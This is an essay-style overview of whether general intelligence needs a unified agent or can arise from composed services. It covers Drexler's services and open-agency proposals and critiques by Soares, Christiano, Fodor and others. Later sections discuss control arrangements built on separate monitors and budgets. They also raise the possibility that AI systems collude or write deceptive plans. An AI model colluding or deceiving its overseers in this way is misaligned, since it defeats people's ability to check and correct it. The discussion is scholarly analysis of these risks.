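# Whether general intelligence needs a unified agent or can arise from composed processes

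## What the question asks and the terms it needs

General intelligence is the ability to perform, or learn to perform, tasks across most domains. Humans have it in a form in which one creature learns, forms aims, plans and acts. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and philosophy disagree about whether general intelligence requires that form or whether it is just the only example we have. Some hold that general intelligence needs a unified agent, a single system whose beliefs, goals, planning and action are coherent and persist over time. Others hold that it can arise from many limited processes joined by feedback, none of which is generally intelligent in its role. A third group doubts that there is one right level at which to look for the agent, and finds agency in people, their parts and the institutions they belong to.

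A town wants a bridge across a river, and one engineer runs the whole project. She walks the banks, takes soil samples, chooses a steel arch, calculates the loads, orders the steel and directs the crew. When the eastern bank turns out to be softer than she thought, she moves the foundation. Because she has the whole design in her head, she sees at once that the arch must be longer and that she must order more steel.

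Now the same town gives the work to a chain of people. A planning office draws up four schemes. Outside critics find that one would flood the mill upstream, and the council chooses among the other three, mostly on price. Contractors build the piers, the deck and the approaches. Each contract is a bounded task, with fixed scope, time and money, and ends when the work is done. An inspector crushes samples of concrete and rejects a bad batch. When soft ground is reported on the eastern bank, the planning office revises the design. The bridge opens, though nobody in the chain could have built it alone or could explain all of it. Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for his early work on nanotechnology, observes in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that people already organise ambitious projects this way, and that spacecraft have reached the Moon without any one person understanding everything.

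The comparison has a weakness, because every link in the town's chain is a human being, and the inspector can work out what to do when something comes up that the contract does not cover. A large part of the dispute is whether the chain would still work if each link could do only its own job. Drexler makes a related point in an essay on "open agencies", his name for AI systems organised like the chain. He notes that dividing the labour does not require limiting the competence of each part, since very capable systems could fill any or all of the roles. So a successful organisation is evidence of what limited parts can do only to the extent that its members did not need their general intelligence to play their roles.

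### Three separate questions

Arguments about cases like the bridge tend to run three questions together.

*Can composed processes reach general intelligence at all?* To show that they can, the chain that produced a bridge would also have to produce a hospital, a vaccine and a tax code, and then something that nobody had in mind when they set it up. It would need to put together new chains for new jobs.

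*Can they match a unified agent in cost and speed?* A composed process might be able to do everything a unified agent can, but more slowly or at greater cost. The engineer needed only a moment's thought to connect the soft bank with the steel order, while the chain needed a report, a meeting and new drawings. But the chain can pour concrete while the council is still arguing about the railings, and it does not stop when one member falls ill. Drexler grants that a single agent may be more efficient for driving a car or playing a board game, where decisions follow quickly on one another. He expects composed processes to have the advantage in jobs like building a factory or developing a drug, which require several skills coordinated over time.

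*Is the resulting system itself an agent?* The council members want a bridge, but it is less clear that the whole arrangement of office, council, contractors and inspectors wants one. It could, because whether something is an agent depends on how it selects its actions, not on what it is made of. Philosophers call a collective that acts on attitudes of its own a group agent.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone can believe that composed processes could reach general intelligence and still expect unified agents to replace them because they cost less. Someone else can believe that a composed process could reach general intelligence only by becoming an agent, so composition would not offer a way to get the intelligence without the agent.

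That hope explains much of the interest in the question among people who think about the risks of advanced AI. If general intelligence needs a unified agent, anyone who builds it also builds something with goals, and has to ask what those goals are and whether anyone could correct them. If it does not, whether those questions arise may depend on how the system is designed. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler accepts that a system which persistently pursued an unbounded goal would tend to gather resources and protect itself, but he denies that high capability brings such a goal with it. He also says that people might build unified agents even if they could manage without them, so the questions could still arise.

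Neither side has won the argument. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes a model called comprehensive AI services, in which general intelligence belongs to a system of services that can develop new services. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), by a reader who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, calls the ideas important but many of the conclusions doubtful. Clark (2026), in *My agents are working. Are yours?*, credits Drexler with predicting, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter powerful AI as many interacting services. On the other side, Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper by a computer scientist and a philosopher, treat agency as a core element of how AI systems become more intelligent. The overview *Aligning what?* names Richard Ngo, Emmett Shear and Jan Kulveit among those who consider units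 larger and smaller than a single AI system, including cultures that behave somewhat like agents and markets that behave somewhat like intelligences.

### Competence and the capacity to learn

"Intelligence" can mean the ability to learn, as when people call a child intelligent, or the ability to do difficult things, as when they call an expert intelligent. Drexler separates the two with the case of an expert who, because of a drug or an injury, can no longer form long-term memories. People would still call her intelligent because she can solve problems no one else can. He complains that the standard definitions of machine superintelligence blur this distinction. In the 1960s, for example, the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity, which describes competence but leaves out learning.

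In healthy people, performing and learning are hard to separate, because doing a job teaches the person who does it. AI developers routinely separate them by training a system, then releasing a fixed version that performs without changing. The next version can learn from the experience of many machines at once, and each machine then downloads that version without lessons or practice.

In a composed process, the learning may happen in one place and the competent work in another. A bridge inspector may apply the building code for thirty years without learning anything new about concrete, while engineers revise the code after every collapse. The trade as a whole learns, even though many of its members only apply the code.

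Drexler considers the open-ended ability to develop new capabilities essential to general intelligence, so by his definition a system with ten thousand fixed skills would not qualify, however impressive the skills. Under a looser definition, the system would count as generally intelligent if its skills covered most domains. A claim that a firm, a market or a machine has general intelligence could therefore refer either to what it can do now or to what it could become able to do.

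The distinction is sound for finished systems, but it leaves open how they have to learn. Chai and Railton have a serious reply here, which is that an agent learns by acting on its expectations and revising them when the outcome differs. A frozen model may owe its competence to a learning process that looked much more like an agent than the model does.

### Agents, composed processes and loops

An agent is a system that selects actions because of their expected effects on something it is directed towards. Chai and Railton give two simple examples. A robot vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room by moving around it, periodically checks the dust level, and turns itself on or off accordingly. A sponge larva has barely the beginnings of a nervous system, but it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor. A grain of sand might follow the same path through the water,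 but nobody would explain its movement by a goal.

They treat agency as a profile, with seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees:

- representing its surroundings, its own state and the behaviours open to it
- having or acquiring goals
- assigning expected values to possible behaviours
- choosing and starting a behaviour on that basis
- planning sequences of actions and monitoring them
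- learning from the gap between expectation and outcome
- doing all this without outside control

The larva scores low on most of these and cannot plan at all, while an adult human scores high. This approach gives an informative answer to "is it an agent?", but two people can agree about every capacity of a system and still disagree about whether to call it an agent. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, treat this lack of agreement as a weakness of the concept itself. They find no agreed definition in the literature and report that some formal definitions count thermostats and even soap bubbles as agents.

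Drexler (2018), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk that shares its title with the later report, uses machine translation as an example of a capable system that is not an agent. To translate a chemistry textbook well, the system should know chemistry, and to translate a novel well, it should know a good deal about human motives, so its knowledge could in principle be vast. Yet it only turns one string of characters into another, and it pursues no goal between one sentence and the next. If Drexler is right about this case, great knowledge and skill do not by themselves make a system an agent. But this system only translates, so the example does not show whether general intelligence needs a unified agent.

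A *unified agent* is an agent whose beliefs, goals, planning and action are integrated and persist. For example, when someone is planning a move to another city, what she learns about rents on Monday changes where she looks on Tuesday, and months later she still wants to move.

A *composed process* is an arrangement of separate parts that together produce a result, though none is generally intelligent in its role. In the postal system, for example, a letter gets from Lisbon to Oslo even though the person who empties the box, the machine that reads the postcode and the carrier who knows forty streets all work without information about the whole route.

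A *generate-and-select loop* is a process in which some parts produce candidates, others test them, and the results shape the next candidates. A bakery runs such a loop if it tries three new loaves each week, keeps the one that customers buy, and varies it the week after. It may end up with an excellent loaf without knowing why people like it. Drexler puts the same loop at the core of engineering design: formulate a candidate, simulate it, score it against the objectives and constraints, and store what proves useful in a shared library for later designs to build on. He says human engineers organise their work in the same general way.

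They do, but the engineer who built the bridge alone did too, when she sketched arches at her desk and crossed them out. A loop can run between offices or within one person's thinking, so we can infer little about whether a system is unified from finding a loop in it.

### What "unified" can mean

"Unified" has at least four senses. A system can have one body, one set of goals, one store of knowledge, or continuity over time. These mostly occur together in people, so an argument for one is easily mistaken for an argument for all four.

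Having one body, having one set of goals and lasting over time are separate properties, even in familiar cases. A man who wants both to stop smoking and to have a cigarette has one body but, for the moment, no single set of goals. Two people saving for a house together share that goal despite having separate bodies. A university can last for eight centuries even though every member is replaceable and its faculties disagree about its goals.

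| System | One body | One set of goals | One store of knowledge | Continuity over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer working alone | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| An expert who cannot form new memories | Yes | Mostly | Yes, but nothing new stays | Partial |
| The town's chain of offices and contractors | No | In part: a shared project, separate profits | No, the files are in several places | Until the project ends |
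| Copies of one language model on different jobs | No | Only if their instructions agree | Shared from training, separate afterwards | Only if someone keeps records for them |

Drexler makes a longer comparison between organisms and engineered systems. Organisms are distinct individuals that learn from their own experience and have to exist continuously and act in the world. Engineered systems can consist of coordinated components, learn from pooled data and start up on demand, and they don't have to exist continuously or act in the world. In his view, people who imagine advanced AI assume without noticing that it will have all the organism's traits. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that the traits are unnecessary, since a generally intelligent system might need some of them for reasons other than biology. For example, an argument that hard problems require all the relevant knowledge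 in one place would support a single store of knowledge. It would not by itself support a single set of goals, because one store can serve many people who want different things.

### Language models and their copies

Much of the recent argument concerns large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A large language model is a program that continues text. Given "the bridge is closed for", it computes how likely each possible next fragment is, perhaps "repairs" or "the winter", picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The likelihoods come from a very large set of numbers inside the program, which developers set by training. They show the program an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly adjust the numbers to improve its predictions. Picking up something about bridges helps the program predict text about them, and the same holds for contract law and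 grief. Further training shapes the model to follow instructions and complete tasks.

Once training ends, developers usually leave the model's numbers fixed. They can run many copies of the model by loading the same numbers onto many machines, or by using them for many runs on one machine, and giving each run its own text to continue. One copy might be checking a contract while another explains long division. The copies have the same learned knowledge and habits, but none has access to the other copies' text unless a program passes messages between them. When a job ends, the copy ordinarily keeps nothing from it.

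In *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, Drexler points to models that developers copy and run millions of times on thousands of machines. He sees a pool of resources with no distinct entity in it. But if sharing one store of knowledge is the test for being a single intelligence, the copies look more like one intelligence spread across many machines than many separate ones.

A language model that only continues text is hard to describe as pursuing a goal. Developers can change that by placing it inside a program that gives it a goal, lets it use tools such as a web browser, feeds the results back as new text and repeats until the job is done. The industry calls this an AI agent. Chai and Railton note that the goals of such systems still come mostly from the people who operate them, while the systems work out their own sub-goals and plans. Drexler holds that plain language models are not agents,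 but concedes that they can simulate characters who act as agents, and describes agents built on them as opaque and unitary. Gardner and Baulin call the appearance of agency in these systems a facade, but they reserve full agency for things that produce and maintain themselves, which at present are only living organisms. That test is much stricter than asking whether a system selects actions for their expected effects. A program that looks up trains, finds that the last one leaves too early and books a hotel instead meets the looser test to some degree, regardless of what components it is built from.

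## The case that general intelligence needs a unified agent

People have argued in several ways that general intelligence needs a unified agent. Some start from how the parts of a mind depend on one another, or from how any belief can bear on any other. Others start from how creatures learn, what long tasks demand, or what it is to act at all. The arguments differ in how much unity they would establish if they worked, and some come from people who were not writing about AI.

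### Parts that cannot work alone

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes human intelligence as a "supersystem" of many subsystems that depend on one another. Yudkowsky was arguing against researchers who hoped to find a single principle behind intelligence. He compares the parts of a mind to the heart, which supplies oxygen to the rest of the body rather than directly helping a person run down prey, as legs do. A person who loses it dies. He thinks many parts of a mind similarly support other parts. He describes five levels of organisation: code, the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Someone who wonders whether a piano will go up the stairs pictures the staircase, so her planning uses machinery that evolved for seeing.

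He also ties intelligence to action. He argues that a model of the world has no evolutionary use unless it lets an organism choose between futures, and that human intelligence works backwards from a desired outcome to the steps that would bring it about. If that ability rests on interdependent parts, a designer who keeps only some of them should expect the machine to fail outright rather than become slightly less clever. Search trees, theorem provers and the neural networks of the time all ran as standalone tools. He thought this explained both why researchers kept reusing them and why none amounted to a mind.

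The comparison with the heart is open to doubt. The expert who can no longer form long-term memories has lost a major subsystem, yet she still solves problems that no one else can. Dependence between parts also doesn't make a system one agent. The town that builds its bridge through a chain of offices would also stop building if the steel supplier disappeared. Yudkowsky himself warns that being a supersystem isn't enough for intelligence, which requires the right parts doing the right things. No subsystem in his account is generally intelligent by itself, so in one sense the brain he describes is composed too. His argument supports close coupling between the parts, but it doesn't show whether services that exchange messages could be coupled closely enough.

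Language models have since made one of his assumptions less certain. Developers got broad competence by training on a great deal of text with one generic method, without designing the subsystems. But training may have built interdependent parts inside the model, so this success is stronger evidence against the need to design a supersystem by hand than against the need for interdependence.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) proposes twenty-three constraints on general intelligence and argues that progress on one does not carry over to the others. But some of the proposed requirements are collective, such as institutions and the passing of knowledge between generations, so a long list of requirements doesn't by itself favour a single agent. Bakshi also concedes that human intelligence is the only instance anyone can study, which makes it hard to distinguish what general intelligence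 requires from what humans happen to have.

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute poses a similar idea as a dilemma for Drexler, about a plan to divide AI into separate services. He expects that either the division destroys whatever makes the system intelligent, leaving services too weak to matter, or one service keeps enough general intelligence that its builders still face the whole problem of controlling it. He addresses the dilemma to an "Imaginary Eric" and says he is probably misunderstanding the plans he criticises.

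The dilemma assumes that intelligence has a core that is either whole in one place or missing altogether. Soares gives no argument for this in his reply to Drexler. Elsewhere in the same post, he remarks that a huge number of modern human capabilities are in culture and textbooks rather than in genomes. Those capabilities exist even though no single reader has all of them. He could answer that the readers were generally intelligent before they opened a book. That is true, so libraries are weak evidence about what narrow services could do.

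Drexler denies that competence brings long-term goals with it, so his services need not be weak. To answer this, Soares needs reasons to think both that the core of intelligence can't be divided and that whatever contains it would be an agent.

### Any fact may matter

The best-known argument that the core of thinking can't be divided comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who thought other parts of the mind divide quite well. In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) describes modules, specialised mechanisms that each handle one kind of content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* counts nine features in his description, including speed and mandatory operation. He treats a module's isolation from what the rest of the mind knows as perhaps the most important feature. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look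 unequal, even to someone who has just measured them.

Fodor thought that perception and language worked like this, but that deciding what to believe did not. Suppose a man finds water in his cellar after a rainy night. He remembers that his shower has been weak all week and that his last water bill was double the usual. A burst pipe would explain all three facts, while the rain explains only the water in the cellar. He could not have kept a list of relevant facts, because nobody could have told him in advance that his bill had anything to do with his cellar. The burst pipe is also the simpler explanation, but only given his other beliefs. If he learns that the water company has doubled its prices and is repairing the main in the next street, the rain may become the better explanation, although nothing in the cellar has changed.

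The argument generalises from such cases. Any fact may turn out to bear on any belief, and virtues such as simplicity and fit depend on the whole set of beliefs. A sealed module has access to only part of that set, so sealed modules cannot settle what to believe, however many there are. Fodor repeated the argument in 2000 against psychologists who held that the mind consists entirely of modules. Clarke's *The Mind Almost Works That Way* lists the properties that Fodor thought such a mind could not handle: simplicity, relevance, strength and centrality. *Yes, it does*, a reply to Fodor's 2000 book, distinguishes two difficulties. One is that some features of a belief depend on the plan in which it figures. The other is how a mind finds the relevant facts when it cannot check everything it knows.

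Fodor's model for this kind of reasoning is science, in which a discovery in one field can overturn a theory in another. In *So How Does the Mind Work*, Steven Pinker, whose account of the mind Fodor had attacked, replies that Fodor is asking psychology to explain how one mind could do what the scientific community accomplished over millennia. Ordinary common sense achieves much less, and may not need such far-reaching comparisons. This objection also weakens the case for a unified agent. If science is the clearest example of weighing everything against everything, that weighing was done by many people, none of whom had all of it in mind.

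Clarke tries to answer Fodor's concerns within a mind made of modules, and others have proposed modules that combine the outputs of other modules and revise beliefs by rules of thumb. Fodor offered no mechanism of his own. He thought cognitive science had made almost no progress on thought and belief, perhaps because they were not modular, and said that good arguments for this conclusion should be received "with considerable gloom".

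Composed processes need not be sealed off from one another. The man's plumber, his neighbour and the water company could all enter what they know in a shared record. Someone would still have to notice that the entry about the bill was related to the entry about the cellar, so sharing information does not remove the problem of relevance. But if information can be shared, the argument supports only the need for one store of knowledge and some process that can search all of it. It does not show that everyone who uses the store must have the same goals, or that any of them must keep those goals from one week to the next.

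### Learning by acting

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI agents would outperform AI tools, which only advise their users. Some people, including Holden Karnofsky, a writer on philanthropy and AI, had hoped such tools could provide the benefits of advanced AI without agents. Karnofsky proposed that they work like a map program, which scores the possible routes and shows the best one but leaves the driving to the user. Gwern argues that agents would save the time people spend approving each step, which matters for competition between the two designs. They would also be more intelligent, because a system that can choose what to look at, what to test and how long to think will learn more from the same effort.

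A learner that chooses its own examples can need far fewer of them. The essay cites a result for a simple problem in which the number of examples needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ grows like $1/\varepsilon$ if they are chosen at random, but only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ if the learner picks them. Suppose a workshop wants to find, to within a tenth of a degree, the temperature between 0 and 100 degrees at which a glue gives way. Testing at random temperatures would take something like a thousand attempts. Always testing the middle of the remaining range would take ten, provided that the glue gives way at a sharp and repeatable point.

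For some skills, a learner that never acts may get hardly any useful examples. A collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, because a grip takes a long sequence of well-judged movements. A robot can learn to grip by trying its best guess, seeing how it fails and trying a better one. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* also points to AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go that began by predicting the moves in a collection of human games. Playing against itself then took it from professional strength to beyond any human player.

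Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents do at least as well as tools. An agent can always choose only to answer questions, as a tool does, so it does as well as a tool when acting is useless and better when acting helps. But the same reasoning would prove that committees never do worse than their members, since a committee can always hand the whole job to its best member. An extra option helps only if the system knows when to use it. Gwern partly allows for this by assuming that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and looks far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. He also concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train.

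Chai and Railton reach a similar view from biology. Early organisms had to find food and avoid danger, and those that could learn from the results of their own behaviour did both better. Flexible problem-solving therefore evolved together with the agency needed to sustain it. They regard every action as a kind of experiment. Their main machine example is AlphaZero. This successor to AlphaGo learned chess and Go without human games, and its developers reported that it played better as they removed human input.

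These arguments use "action" in a very broad sense. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* counts a neural network as acting when it concentrates on one part of an image or spends longer on a difficult input. Such choices can make the network more accurate without giving it any aims in the world. Experimenting does require acting and learning from the results, but a composed process can divide that work among its parts and still get the benefits. One office can choose the next temperature for the glue, a laboratory can run the test and a third party can update the estimate, and they will need the same ten tests.

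The evidence from machines is also mixed. AlphaGo and AlphaZero learned by acting, but only in games with a clear score, and Chai and Railton note that the open world has no such clear measure of success. Language models got much of their breadth from predicting a fixed body of text, without acting. A defender of learning through action can fairly reply that the text records what people had already found out by acting. On this view, learning still depends on action, but the system that learns can be different from the one that acts. Gwern's own reading list includes Drexler's 2019 report, with a note that Drexler accepts the benefits of agency but still expects narrow tools to win economically.

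Chai and Railton also do not claim that agents must be unified. They describe many recent AI agents as systems of several components. They consider groups of specialised agents promising, but regard coordinating them as still an open problem.

### Long tasks and wanting

Soares makes a separate argument about long tasks with unforeseen obstacles. He says a system wants something "in the behaviorist sense" if it keeps turning back towards the same target whatever gets in its way. This definition doesn't require feelings. A chess program meets it to a small degree, because it steers towards checkmate however its opponent plays.

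He then argues that long tasks require this behaviour because the world is too large and surprising for anyone to write a complete plan in advance. If a biologist has to run twenty experiments, each with three possible results, a full plan would need a separate branch for each of about 3.5 billion sequences of results. The only practical plan is to have the biologist think again after each result. So a system that reliably completes long tasks must be good at finding new ways to its target, and such a system already wants something in his sense. He concludes that an AI system's weakness at long tasks and its lack of wants are more or less the same fact. He does not claim that a system able to complete long tasks will want the particular thing its developers trained it to achieve.

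Paul Christiano, another researcher who works on controlling advanced AI, objects that being good at finding actions that lead to a goal is different from having that goal. For example, the bridge builders might ask an adviser each morning what they should do that day, given everything that has happened so far. When the eastern bank turns out to be soft, the adviser's next answer takes that into account. If the builders finish the bridge and ask about a hospital the next morning, an adviser that merely answers questions well will help just as readily, because it never had the goal of building the bridge.

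Defenders of Soares can reply that the adviser is only one part of the system. The whole system, including the builders and their daily question, did keep returning to the bridge, so it wanted the bridge by Soares's definition. Christiano can accept this. He argues that people can change what this system wants by changing the question, whereas the usual arguments about dangerous AI depend on wants that people cannot control or test. He thinks moving from one kind of want to the other is a sleight of hand.

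Christiano's objection succeeds as far as unity is concerned. Soares gives a good reason to think that a composed process is directed at something while it completes a long task. The town's chain of offices would be directed in this sense, at least until the bridge opened. But he does not show that any single part has the goal, or that the goal lasts after the task ends. Theorems about expected utility do not establish either claim by themselves, since any behaviour can be described as maximising something.

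Christiano faces a harder question about what happens inside the adviser. If the builders ask for the complete design of a new kind of power plant, with a schedule and a list of suppliers, the adviser has to anticipate obstacles and plan around them before anyone starts work. That planning takes place within one system, but it might still be like a chess program's, which gets around its opponent's defences but does nothing to stop someone from tipping over the board. It is partly an empirical question whether training on hard, varied, long tasks would give such a system lasting aims of its own, and the two sides have not agreed on how to measure this.

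### One body and one life

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that action requires a unified agent, however easy or hard the task. She starts from the difference between doing something and having something happen in you. When a doctor taps a man's knee and his leg jerks, the man has not acted. Korsgaard thinks something similar is true when a craving moves someone without the rest of him taking part. In her view, a movement is his action only if he as a whole is its author.

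Korsgaard argues that people are unified because they have one life to lead and must act in it. They do not need to discover some inner thing that makes them one before they can act. A woman who wants both to catch a train and to stay with a sick friend has only one body, so she has to settle the conflict. When she deliberates, she regards herself as the one who chooses between her desires, not as a place where the stronger desire wins. Long projects require the same unity over time. A medical student would have no reason to study tonight unless she treated the person who will sit the final examinations as herself.

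This argument applies to general intelligence only if performing tasks across most domains requires action in Korsgaard's full sense. She does not defend that claim, because her subject is persons, and it is not obviously true. A system can translate novels and find errors in proofs without having to act as a unified whole. The facts about bodies may also be different for machines. A developer can run two copies of a language model and give each a different job, so the model does not have to choose between the jobs.

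Even so, the pressure towards unity she describes applies to more than human bodies. The town has one budget and one narrow stretch of river, so it cannot build both an arch and a suspension bridge there, and the council votes to choose one. Chai and Railton argue that corporations and public institutions pursue goals of their own, own property, outlive their members and answer for breaking the law, without a unified psyche. Korsgaard herself uses Plato's comparison of a person to a city, in which a constitution lets many parts act as one. If that comparison holds, the need to act with one body or one budget explains why a system should have a way of reaching one decision, but its many parts may still disagree.

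### Whether even ability is the same as unity

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) seems to bring some of these ideas together in a proposal for measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). Fourati objects to scoring a system by its average ability, because great strength in mathematics can then hide a complete lack of memory. On this view, general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain. "Coherence" here means balance between abilities, not the consistency of a system's choices.

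The measure uses a family of averages. For $n$ abilities with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the average with exponent $p$ is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

At $p = 1$ this is the arithmetic mean. As $p$ falls, low scores pull the result down more strongly. At $p = 0$ the formula is undefined, but its limit is the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of the scores. At $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. Fourati averages $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from $-1$ to 1, so that the final score does not depend on choosing one of them.

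Suppose a system has ten abilities, nine scored at 0.9 and one at 0.1. Its arithmetic mean is 0.82, its geometric mean 0.72 and its harmonic mean 0.5. The table gives these means as percentages, along with Fourati's results for two OpenAI models. Those results are based on scores that Hendrycks and colleagues had published for ten cognitive domains.

| System | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Fourati's measure |
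|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine abilities at 90%, one at 10% | 82 | 72 | 50 | 70 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 58 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5 falls so far because it scored zero for storing long-term memories. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth. A floor of one hundredth would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 16% to about 40%. To support the measure, Fourati notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, where two versions scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support because percentages on different tests may not be comparable.

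Even scores across domains are neither necessary nor sufficient for being a unified agent. Ten specialists, each scoring 0.9 in a different domain, could pass every question to the right person and score 0.9 as a group by all of these averages, without being a unified agent. The expert who cannot form new memories is one agent, but the penalty would greatly reduce her score. Fourati's reason for the penalty, which is closer to Yudkowsky's argument than to Korsgaard's, is that abilities depend on one another. Poor working memory, for example, impairs reasoning. But if poor memory has already lowered a system's score for reasoning, the penalty partly counts the same weakness twice.

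The measure may even give composed systems higher scores. Fourati simulates an improved GPT-5 by raising its score for storing memories from 0 to 30% and keeping its other scores the same, and the overall score rises substantially. A developer could try to get that improvement by connecting the model to a separate database.

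## The case that composed processes are enough

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, describes the mind as many small processes, none of which has a mind of its own. When a child stacks blocks, a process that Minsky calls Builder switches on others that find a block, grasp it and put it on the pile. None of these processes could build a tower alone. Minsky calls them "agents", although most are too simple to select actions for their expected effects. He thinks intelligence comes from their variety rather than from any single principle. But all the processes in his example belong to one child, so even if he is right that mindless parts can make up a mind, that mind could still be a unified agent. Drexler argues that the parts need not belong to one creature.

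### Services that make new services

The basic unit of Drexler's 2019 model is the service, a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. A service that designs aircraft, for example, could call on narrower services that calculate airflow or estimate costs. Clients have to know what a service delivers but not how it works, and programmers already build large systems this way.

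He then distinguishes developing a system from using it. A translation program doesn't need to contain the machinery that produced it. Its developers can use far more data and computing power to build it than any single translation would justify, and they can test it at length because it won't change after release. It also doesn't need to keep learning, because its developers can train a new version instead.

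Drexler argues that a collection of fixed programs can be generally intelligent if developing new programs is also a service. Suppose a clinic wants a program that recognises a rare bone disease in X-rays, and no existing service can do it. One service identifies what the clinic needs and prompts it to clarify anything unclear. Others collect X-rays, choose a design, train the program and test for cases where it fails. The clinic then gets a fixed program. The system as a whole can now recognise the disease, although none of the development services can. Drexler requires this open-ended capacity of general intelligence, and he points out that no system has to modify itself to provide it.

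The system also has to match each job to a service. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together and each service covers an area, like a tile. Neural networks, the programs behind most modern AI, already represent images, texts and products as long lists of numbers, with similar things getting similar lists. If tasks and services had such lists too, a program could pick the service whose list was nearest to the task's. He cites a search method, used by the retailer Alibaba to recommend products, that finds 100 close matches among more than ten million lists within milliseconds. A task that fell into a gap between tiles would go to slower and more expensive services, which would adapt an existing program or develop a new one.

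The hard part of this matching is probably Fodor's problem of relevance rather than speed, because which service counts as nearest depends on the facts included in the request. For example, a man with a leaking pipe may be matched with a flood-damage service instead of a plumber if he reports water in his cellar after a rainy night but doesn't think to mention his high water bill.

Drexler applies the same reasoning to AI research, which consists of tasks that people now do, such as designing training methods and building tests. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate these, and better AI services would then speed up the development of still better ones. In Drexler's model, this feedback runs through many separate tasks, none of which requires universal competence, whereas earlier writers had mostly imagined it inside one machine that rewrites itself. The development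 services could build agents for clients, such as one that drives a car, but would not need such agents for their own work.

This puts most of the difficulty into the development services, which would have to interpret requests from any field and produce designs that nobody had tried. The automated examples available in 2019 were much narrower. Programs searched for better neural networks among options that people had defined, and Drexler expected that defining new options would depend on human insight for some time. He replies that a unified agent would need all the same functions and would only make them harder to see. That is a good answer to the claim that an agent would be simpler, but it doesn't show that the functions still work when separated.

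His definitions also make the claim hard to test. He counts every general capability as a service, including coordinating all the other services behind one seamless interface, so a client could not easily tell such a system from a very compliant agent.

Drexler argues that broad competence usually comes from coordinating narrower kinds. People can study organic chemistry and financial management in parallel because each subject requires little knowledge of the other, and he sees little to gain from merging them. He also describes a 2017 translation system that contained thousands of small neural networks. A managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them, and during training they came to specialise in different aspects of language without anyone assigning the specialities. This suggests that specialisation can help even within a task that looks indivisible. But the developers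 trained these networks together as parts of one system, which fits Yudkowsky's picture of interdependent subsystems at least as well as the idea of separate services.

Drexler accepts that unified agents are possible and could be dangerous. He thinks advanced services would make them easier to build, and that they will probably appear unless someone actively prevents it, because many people want to build them. He sees no sharp line between safe services and dangerous agents, and he warns that linked services might behave like an agent without anyone intending it. But he denies that unified agents would be worth much to people who already had the services.

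### Proposals, critics and choices

In his later essay on open agencies, Drexler describes how AI systems could carry out a large project under human guidance. Several generative models, which produce text or designs on request, propose competing plans. Other systems criticise and compare the plans to help people choose one. Agents with limited tasks, budgets and schedules then carry it out in small steps, while separate monitors report on the results so that people can revise the plan.

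Drexler notes that people already use AI this way to plan travel. Someone might ask for a week in Portugal and get five itineraries. A second program flags one that allows only four minutes to change trains in Porto. The traveler chooses another and lets a booking program spend up to 900 euros. The other four itineraries are discarded. Drexler thinks this matters because a generative model gets its goal from the request, so it has no reason of its own to defend a rejected plan.

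In the 2019 report, Drexler argues that people could keep strategic decisions for themselves without much disadvantage. Handing split-second decisions to a machine may give an advantage in a battle or a fast market. But strategic decisions usually leave time to think, and a system that could make an excellent decision could also suggest excellent options. His argument depends on strategy remaining slow and on people being able to recognise the best option.

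A reader's comment on *The open agency model* accuses Drexler of attacking a straw man, since developers could impose time and budget limits on unitary agents too. The reader also doubts that a written plan is enough, and thinks engineers would have to examine what happened inside the model as it wrote the plan to check that it was not deceptive. The first point is correct, and it means that any advantage of open agencies must come from the separation of roles. On the second, Drexler has argued in forum comments that people need to understand the proposals more than the processes behind them. A plan has to specify concrete actions that others can carry out, and evaluators can reject any plan whose explanation does not survive scrutiny, though this safeguard depends on how good the evaluators are.

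The separation of roles is also central to Drexler's answer to Soares, who argued that dividing AI into services would either destroy its intelligence or leave one service with all the dangers of a general AI. Drexler replies that he never assumed the components' intelligence must be limited. He argues that even superintelligent systems would find it difficult to collude if developers made them different. In another comment, he says that AI systems a critic had called weak could still excel at bounded tasks such as engineering design and strategic planning.

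Drexler's answer weakens the dilemma as an objection to his plan for controlling AI, but it helps less with the question of what general intelligence requires. If one of the models that propose plans is already generally intelligent, the critics and budgets around it may explain how people could control it, but they don't explain where its general intelligence came from.

### How much the tests contribute

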